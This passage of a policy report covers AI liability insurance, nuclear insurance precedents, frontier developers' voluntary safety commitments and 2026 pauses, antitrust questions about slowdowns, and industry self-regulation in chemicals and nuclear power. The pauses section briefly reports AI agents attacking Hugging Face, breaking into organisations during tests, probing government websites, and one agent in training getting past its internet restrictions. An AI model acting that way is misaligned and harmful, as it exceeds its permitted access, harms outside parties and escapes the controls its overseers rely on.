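Anthropic described the same shortage in its share prospectus, as quoted in the National Law Review. It warned that after a catastrophic incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm. Companies list every conceivable danger in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic's insurance had already failed to cover the whole of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that it agreed in 2025. Sellers (2026), in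 *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the company is in effect insuring some of the parties it deals with, because it has given them uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay their losses without limit.

Many businesses that use AI have relied on older insurance policies that neither mention nor exclude it. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is covered in this "silent" way. Insurers charge no specific premium for this risk, so a business that uses AI carelessly pays the same as one that uses it well.

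In 2026, insurers began to close that gap by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions in January, according to the law firm Fenwick. They apply to general liability policies, the basic cover that most businesses carry against injuring people or damaging property. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI, according to an article in the National Law Review. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to approve exclusions, and more than 80 per cent of the requests were granted, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

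By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states. The filings overstate the loss of cover, because an insurer that files an exclusion doesn't have to use it. Bloomberg Law described the rollout so far as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers in October that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere for cover. The first court cases may concern policies for professional mistakes and for company directors, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

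An exclusion is a crude signal because it applies equally to the products of careful and careless developers. Businesses learn from it only that insurers consider AI risks hard to price. It does end moral hazard, because a business that loses its cover must bear the loss itself, and a large business may then check AI tools more thoroughly before buying them. But a small business that could never have paid the damages has little more to lose than before, and anyone it injures has no insurer to collect from.

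Policies written specifically for AI could reward good developers more precisely, but their wording often fits frontier systems badly. Some cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, so a business that replaces its model every few months would have to keep checking that its policy covered the new one. Others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer cannot explain. Anthropic itself says that developers cannot fully control what their models do.

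None of this visibly slowed the growth in demand for frontier AI. Insurers were also competing to cover the data centres behind that growth, business that Aon called "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity." They know how to price damage to buildings and equipment. By covering data centres, they were helping to finance the expansion of AI while avoiding much of the liability for harm it might cause.

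### What nuclear insurers did and what the law required

Nuclear power has the longest record of insurance against rare disasters. When American companies were planning commercial reactors in the 1950s, private insurers offered $60 million of liability cover, roughly $700 million in today's money and far less than a serious accident might cost. Insurers and power companies said they needed government support to go ahead. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided $500 million in government cover and capped the industry's total liability for an accident. Congress later changed how cover was split between the government and private insurers.

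| | What the law required | What insurers and operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Basic cover | Operators had to buy liability insurance | A pool of private insurers sold it and monitored the plants |
| Larger losses | The government paid at first; since 1975, all operators must contribute after a major accident | Operators created no mutual of their own until after Three Mile Island |
| Help for victims | Private insurers have a role in the government's emergency plan | Insurers keep money and claims staff ready |
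| Safety standards | Federal regulators can revoke a licence | A later mutual made peer inspection a condition of cover and used the results to set premiums |

The Act created a market. With a predictable limit on their liability, private insurers and operators took on more responsibility over time, and Congress phased out most of the government's cover. But the Act did little to put a price on danger. Trout observes that the government charged essentially flat fees for its layer of cover, so careful operators saved nothing on it. The cap on liability also left potential victims bearing part of the risk from the largest accidents.

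American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of private insurers, tried to monitor its customers and was already covering them when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Sceptics take the accident as evidence that insurance failed. Trout grants that they have a point, although nobody knows how many more accidents there would have been without the pool.

He is more impressed by Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual that operators founded after the accident. He notes that the 1975 rule already made operators share one another's losses, but they had to pay only after a disaster. They did not organise to police one another until they had lived through an accident and begun paying premiums in advance. This fits the idea that a regular bill changes behaviour more than a remote liability does, though the accident itself could explain the change equally well.

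The mutual is an imperfect model for AI because it mainly insures operators against damage to their own plants and the cost of lost electricity. A reactor accident bad enough to harm people nearby will usually wreck the reactor too, so operators protect other people while protecting their own property. An AI developer's model could do great harm to strangers without damaging the developer's data centres. The mutual also worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant, and no American regulator had comparable power over a frontier developer in 2026.

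### Who should cover the largest losses

Some insurance executives want the American government to provide a similar backstop for AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to build an AI insurance market, including a staged backstop similar to Price-Anderson. Allen, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, wants insurance to speed up AI adoption rather than slow it. That is a reasonable aim for businesses that would benefit from AI but fear an uninsured loss. It could also increase what developers stand to gain, and so strengthen the temptation to race, unless insurers demanded better safeguards in return.

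AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests borrowing a different tool from the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which the United States created after the September 2001 attacks. Each year the programme collects data from insurers in an exercise that combines underwriting with a kind of war game. An equivalent for AI would give insurers and officials a common set of disaster scenarios before anyone had to make a claim. It could help insurers decide how much to charge a careless developer, though it would not impose that cost by itself.

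For losses that private insurers cannot cover, Trout has suggested that the government charge developers a premium based on their risk. This would work like a tax on expected harm, and the revenue could fund safety work. The developer's incentive to reduce risk depends on how the government charges. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and private insurers cover the first $20 billion. Halving the risk saves the developer $100 million a year in private premiums. If the government covers the remaining $80 billion and charges a premium equal to the expected loss, halving the risk saves another $400 million. If it charges a flat fee, the developer saves nothing more, and if it charges nothing, taxpayers give the developer a subsidy worth $800 million a year.

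Governments have found it hard to price insurance according to risk. The American flood insurance programme has long struggled to set adequate prices. The American terrorism insurance programme charges flat rates, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that the terrorism programme has encouraged more risk-taking among insurers than similar programmes in other rich countries.

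## Voluntary commitments by AI developers

Customers, auditors and insurers can press frontier AI developers to take more care, and developers can also publicly promise to restrain themselves. In Han and colleagues' commitment model, firms kept their promises when they made them to one another and were slowed down for breaking them. AI developers have made many of their promises individually, and the main penalty for breaking one of these is public disapproval.

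### The race to the top

One company's promise could still restrain its rivals if they copied it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. In his account, rivals can adopt the safety techniques that a careful company publishes, and they may match its practices because these attract the best staff. He also expects the public to be better able to oversee the industry when a company publishes detailed analyses of its risks.

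The clearest example from 2026 is the promise to admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic made unilaterally and OpenAI then matched. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises both commitments but says that neither company has delivered the full access it offered, partly because each has intellectual property to protect.

A practice should spread when a rival would lose less by matching it than by refusing. Suppose a rival that refused to admit evaluators would lose recruits worth 2 units to it, while admitting them would set it back by 1 unit. It would then admit them. If matching a long training delay would set it back by 5 units, the same loss of recruits would not persuade it to delay. The race to the top should therefore work best for precautions that take little time, and worst for slowing down.

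Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead in capability gives its rivals a reason to speed up as well as to take care. Amodei concedes this, but says in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If it works nearly as well from second place, Anthropic could keep much of its influence while accelerating the field less, but nobody has measured how much influence it would lose.

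### If-then promises

Developers set out many of their promises about dangerous models in safety frameworks, which usually take an if-then form. If a model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have safeguards in place, such as stronger security against theft or a system that blocks dangerous requests, before it goes further.

A company that makes a conditional commitment does not have to slow down until it has a specific reason to. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what should happen once a test finds the danger. But the company chooses the threshold, can rewrite the framework, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. METR's reviewers, for instance, thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's early warning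 thresholds.

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported that Anthropic made the change to avoid slowing development (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

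If one company pauses, much of the danger remains. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 27 per cent. If one stops for good and the others carry on as before, the chance falls only to 19 per cent, and the company that stopped has given up the prize. In the race game, too, a firm that plays safe against an unsafe rival earns nothing. Still, a fall from 27 to 19 per cent is worth having, and the old pledge offered it even when rivals refused to stop.

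In the commitment model, a firm plays safe if its rival has made the same promise, so the rival can bring about mutual restraint by promising. Under Anthropic's new condition, as Semafor reported it, the rival has to fall behind first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that Amodei described American frontier developers as rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, Anthropic would hardly ever have to pause.

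The next three companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had also weakened or dropped their promises to pause, the commitments most likely to slow the race.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers nevertheless held back work several times between August and November 2026.

| Company | What it held back | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models | Its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
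| Anthropic, August | Its riskier training tasks | Its models broke into three organisations during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | An agent in training got past its internet restrictions | Until it had more safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers raised safety concerns | A successor was available by December |
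| Anthropic, November | Training of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

OpenAI described its first pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported the escape that preceded OpenAI's second pause, but the Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the halted release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said it needed to balance releasing the model against its unauthorised behaviour.

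The first four cases are weak evidence of voluntary restraint. A company whose agents have just attacked someone else's computers already has reason to stop, because it cannot rely on its controls and may face lawsuits. OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit in which Florida had asked a judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. After that filing, a company spokesman said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume without additional safeguards.

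OpenAI's rivals do not appear to have stopped when it did. Anthropic finished training two new models between August and October. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Gray Swan's tracker included GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so OpenAI had released a successor to the withheld model within about three months.

Anthropic's November delay is a better test of voluntary restraint, because Amodei says that no incident caused it. He wrote in his essay that the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. It moved the start from November to January 2027 and will wait longer if its security and alignment work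 is not good enough by then (Mynavi News, 2026, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*).

During the six-week delay in pretraining, Anthropic began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was revising its training data and tasks. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Smaller-scale research continued, so the company did not necessarily lose six weeks of progress.

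Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. The commercial harm looks smaller in Gan's model, where a stop of that length might lower a company's chance of winning by only around 2 percentage points. Both descriptions can be right if the race is far from over, because a company that loses a narrow lead can regain it.

In their first reactions, other companies did not follow with delays of their own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails, which did not slow it down. Google's four releases indicate the pace that Anthropic had to match, but they came before Amodei's announcement and so don't show how Google responded to it.

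Anthropic also began testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes a model that advances the frontier. During this period, it does not use the model to improve later models, though the model can still do safety and security work. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next one. Otherwise, better models could speed up AI research until people no longer had time to check the results.

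Amodei wants the law to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, while Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. METR's study of Anthropic's research took around 11 weeks, which would fit within 90 days but is far longer than 14. A short wait is easier for a company to accept while its rivals keep using their newest models.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic can therefore drop them without breaking its word. The delay is still more believable than a promise to delay, because Anthropic has already lost some of that time. In CSET's terms, the delay is a sunk cost. Outsiders can infer something from it about Anthropic's priorities this winter, but much less about what the company will do next year.

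### The White House commitments of 2023

Companies can reduce the disadvantage of acting alone by making the same promise together. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, report on what their models could do, and protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

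*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to study risks to society, for example, became four indicators, including whether the company empowered its trust and safety teams and whether it took steps to protect children. A company earned a point if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

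The average score was 53 per cent, or about 16 of 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. This commitment had three indicators, worth one point each, which covered cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on staff access. The 16 companies together earned about 8 of 48 possible points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of these, out of a possible 15 between them, and the other 11 companies earned none.

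A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments, and they may keep quiet about their defences to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories, such as those that mostly use other companies' models, had few weights to protect. The scores can also overstate a company's compliance, because Wang and colleagues relied on companies' own documents and did not inspect their internal practices. They measured public evidence of compliance, which is what outsiders would have to rely on when deciding whether to believe a promise.

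The study cannot show what effect the commitments had. Its searches for evidence went back to the start of 2023, months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for things it was already doing. It also did not compare signatories with companies that had not signed. Frontier Model Forum members may have scored well because of the commitments, or because companies that already cared about safety were more likely to join the forum and publish what they did.

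The wording made it hard to hold companies to their promises, even in public argument. At first, the promises applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a developer that stayed just behind the frontier could keep releasing models without being covered. For companies that joined in September 2023, they applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises that fit each company's business, and a public report six months later on what each company changed.

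### Seoul and the 2026 accord

The promises companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were easier to check in one respect, because they had a deadline. Sixteen companies, including some in China, France and South Korea, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each was to set thresholds for intolerable risk. In a joint if-then pledge, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

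Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had all published frameworks or updates. Publishing a framework is much easier than following it. The Future of Life Institute's index is the closest thing to a later check on compliance, and in the 2025 edition the institute concluded that companies' practices fell short of their public commitments.

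On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with President Trump. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes its four promises. Each company promises to run robust internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, and to empower an internal team to make sure the controls work. It also promises to have an outside auditor assess how well it does both, and to have an independent board committee oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

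This is an improvement on 2023, when nobody had the job of checking. But the company chooses the auditor, as factories did under the old system in Gujarat, and the auditor reports its findings to the company's own board. Neither Cato's favourable description nor the critical one in AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* mentions any duty to publish them. AI Central points out that the accord is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout for companies' commitments, and sets no deadlines or penalties.

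| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15, later 16 | 16 at first | 6 |
| Main promise | Test models, protect them and report on them | Publish a framework with risk thresholds | Set up internal controls, an outside audit and board oversight |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | None |
| Outside check | None | None | An auditor the company chooses |
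| When a company must stop | Never | When it cannot keep risk below its own threshold | Never |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

Cato argues that the accord has more force than it appears to, because the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks a public promise. The accord's use of "should" makes this harder, since the commission would have to show that the company had promised something definite. AI Central claims that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, the companies could keep all four of the accord's promises without changing anything or slowing down.

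### A standards body for the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned a more permanent arrangement, a shared standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on this with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to the press. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

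The body would turn the companies' safety promises into specific, testable standards, which is close to what Wang and colleagues recommended. The companies had not decided whether the body would test models itself or only write the standards, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*. They had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about running it.

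Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the planned authority is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is private, but federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to it, and a government agency supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business. A purely private AI body would have less power over its members, because a developer could leave and go on training models.

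### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

A standards body could do more to restrain the race if its members agreed on how fast to develop AI, but that is the kind of agreement most likely to break American antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A pact to delay better models would reduce competition for customers, who could complain that they were getting worse products for their money, as car buyers could if carmakers agreed to delay a better engine.

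Safety is not a reliable defence in a US antitrust case. In 1978, the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on members bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the court would not accept that competition was itself unreasonable. AI companies would find it easier to defend a narrow agreement, such as one to use the same test for biological risks, because they would still compete in everything else.

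*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying users of AI services filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California on 18 September. They claim that a deal to slow down AI development reduces the value of their subscriptions. Their main evidence is that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown on 12 September, and that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

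The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The case depends on whether the companies made an agreement or only expressed the same opinion. The companies' own statements may hurt them. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and that Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. However, the companies' conduct that autumn hardly looked coordinated, since some trained and released new models while another had paused.

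The suit exposes a conflict between making a promise credible and keeping it lawful. Rivals are more likely to trust an agreement with clear terms, regular checks and a penalty for cheating, but these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. A vague endorsement of slowing down is legally safer for a company but gives its rivals little reason to slow down too.

The case was still at an early stage in late October. Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that the users were asking the judge not to let SpaceXAI separate its part of the case and take it to arbitration, a private alternative to court.

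AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that the leading companies might be protecting themselves from competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern.

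Miller lends some support to Woodward's view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, which argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver implies. A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance. One model for it is a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks.

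But Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement may not settle whether companies can coordinate the pace of development, the capabilities they build or the timing of releases. Companies therefore have the clearest permission to cooperate on measures that would not change the speed of the race. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still left open whether a joint slowdown would need an exemption.

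On 12 November, a group of nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop AI companies from further developing the most advanced models, Hindustan Times reports. Their suit quotes the companies' own leaders on the danger. A court order or a law would remove much of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing among themselves to slow down. In September, Amodei had made the weaker request that the government mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them.

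### The case for self-policing

The best defence of voluntary commitments, which doesn't depend on trusting the companies, is that they let legislators see whether a precaution works before requiring it. Airlines, for example, adopted safety practices through their own associations long before some of those practices became law. Wildeford argues that governments struggle to write good rules for a technology they don't yet understand. The American law on environmental reviews, for instance, was well intended but has held up clean energy projects for years.

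Commitments can also strengthen existing law. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do. Once most frontier developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, a developer that skips these tests will struggle to argue that it took reasonable care. This could affect even a company that made no commitment. Wildeford adds that misusing AI is often illegal already. Regulators used a robocall law from 1991 to fine a political consultant $6 million for calls in which AI imitated President Biden's voice.

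In support of the 2026 accord, Cato also argues that an auditor who examines a company's procedures may find a flaw before it harms anyone, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards. Cato adds that the company can then change its procedures as quickly as its models change, without waiting for a legislature. It also counts the freedom to choose an auditor as an advantage, because this avoids the delays of government licensing. The Gujarat experiment is a strong reason to doubt this last claim, but not the others.

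The argument from negligence can also protect developers. If the leading developers all drop their promises to pause, a company that carries on without adequate safeguards can say it followed normal practice. Wildeford himself cites Google as an example of how easily promises lapse. In 2018, after staff protests, the company said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition.

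Voluntary commitments also depend on a government that will step in when companies break them. Wildeford describes this threat as a powerful incentive, but only while governments and the public are paying attention. The threat was weak in the autumn of 2026, when the White House had just chosen self-policing over legislation. Wildeford's example of learning from disaster is Pennsylvania, which passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. But an AI catastrophe might do far more harm before anyone could write the rule that would have prevented it.

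The case for voluntary commitments is hardest to defend where it assumes there is time to turn them into law. Aviation had decades to do so, while Anthropic finished training two frontier models within about three months. Anthropic has perhaps the strongest claim to have made self-restraint work, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He argues that the rules have to bind every company because a single one that ignores the precautions could endanger everyone. He has said he intends to make campaigning for such a law one of his priorities.

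## Self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power and DNA synthesis

Chemical companies, nuclear power operators and firms that make DNA to order have regulated themselves for much longer than frontier developers, which started only a few years ago. Each of the three industries set up its own body or programme to do this, but they worked under very different conditions.

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | DNA synthesis |
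|---|---|---|---|
| Body or programme | Responsible Care (1989) | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (1979) | International Gene Synthesis Consortium (2009) |
| Number of firms | About 1,500 in the US, of which 130 took part at first | 26 US utilities in 2011, all members | Members have perhaps 80 per cent of world capacity, and many smaller firms have not joined |
| What outsiders can see | Each large plant's yearly toxic emissions | Shutdowns and the regulator's findings, but not the institute's ratings | Very little, unless they place test orders |
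| Power over members | Expulsion, which nobody had suffered by 2000 | Ratings, pressure from other chief executives, and the backing of insurers and the regulator | Expulsion, after which a firm can go on selling |
| Role of the state | Pollution and safety rules for every plant | A licence, without which no reactor can run | Mostly guidance and conditions on research money |

### Responsible Care

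In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the chemical industry as a whole. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The main trade association, since renamed the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt.

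Members promised to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets, and could meet a requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by redesigning a production line or by using less office paper. Each year, the company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the assessment.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had become cleaner. The test was possible because American factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the government since 1987. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 to 160 of these firms were members, but they owned about a third of the plants.

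Raw emissions are a poor measure of how well a chemical plant is run, because plants differ in size and in what they make. King and Lenox therefore weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They counted a firm as improving if its plants' average score fell from one year to the next, and compared the firms that had joined with chemical firms that had not.

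Firms that polluted more than was typical for their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also ran a stricter analysis, which in effect compared firms with themselves before and after they joined or left. The difference was not statistically significant in this analysis, but the test was weak because few firms had changed status. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not sped up its members' improvement than that it had slowed it.

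Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. The association could truthfully have pointed to its members' progress, even though firms outside the programme were progressing faster. After 1990, non-members' progress sped up while members kept to about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and officials may have turned their attention to the firms that had not joined.

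In Spence's terms, membership was a poor signal because a dirty firm could join almost as easily as a clean one. The association had not expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association also had limited reason to be strict. It wanted to protect the industry's reputation, and as King and Lenox point out, it could do that by changing what people thought as well as what factories released.

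The improvement may also have been slow because of which firms joined. A firm that finds pollution hard to cut may join to get help, and would have improved slowly whatever the programme did. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this by using circumstances at a firm's other plants that would make it more likely to join without directly changing pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, if local officials force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, the company can join at less extra cost, but its plant in Louisiana is no cleaner as a result.

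A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to equivalent plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase cancelled out between three and four years of reductions.

The size of this effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and found no reliable difference on average, though some of its analyses showed pollution increases of 7 to 9 per cent. The method would also mislead if Dow used what it learned at its New Jersey plants to clean up those in Louisiana. But neither version of the paper found the reduction in pollution that members had promised.

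The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 per cent. The estimate dropped to 0.66 when they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that the larger estimate was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser test than the usual 5 per cent. Members' plants had more accidents than the others before any adjustment, so the result depends heavily on the adjustment being right.

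If Responsible Care did more to prevent accidents than to cut pollution, the reason is probably that accidents cost companies money. An explosion injures a company's own workers and raises its insurance and legal costs. Managers can prevent many accidents through closer attention, and it would have helped that chief executives signed safety reports and pressed one another at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often required new equipment, and many of the emissions were legal anyway, so companies seem to have had less to lose by breaking that part of the promise.

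### When outsiders began to check

The industry accepted some of the criticism. An official quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, outside auditors had to certify every member. King and Lenox had hoped for such a change, and in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* King lists impartial checking as a common feature of successful programmes.

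Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared members with non-members before and after the certification rule took effect and found no discernible effect on emissions, on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on their frequency or severity. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest improvement. The emissions study is less likely to have done so, because plants report emissions every year.

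The result suggests that certification may not make a weak commitment effective. Auditors checked that a company had a management system, much as ISO/IEC 42001 auditors do for AI, and a company could pass without reducing its emissions. In the honest audits in Gujarat, by contrast, auditors measured pollution and sent the results to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity.

The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that outside auditors check nearly 1,200 facilities and that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 per cent since 2017. As in the 1990s, the fall could have happened without the programme.

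### Peer inspection in nuclear power

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, describes its success as surprising and attributes it to the operators' shared risk. An accident at one plant could ruin the other operators, so each had a stake in how the worst one ran its plant. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill said much the same of oil drilling. The commission also warned that the institute would be hard to copy, partly because only 26 utilities owned all the country's reactors.

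The institute inspects each plant about every two years, a process described in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 national safety report. Full reviews have traditionally used teams of 18 to 25 people, with smaller visits in between. Many inspectors work at other plants, and the institute expected to borrow about 650 of them for short assignments in 2025. Inspectors watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and training, and compare what they see with the institute's standards, which go beyond the legal minimum.

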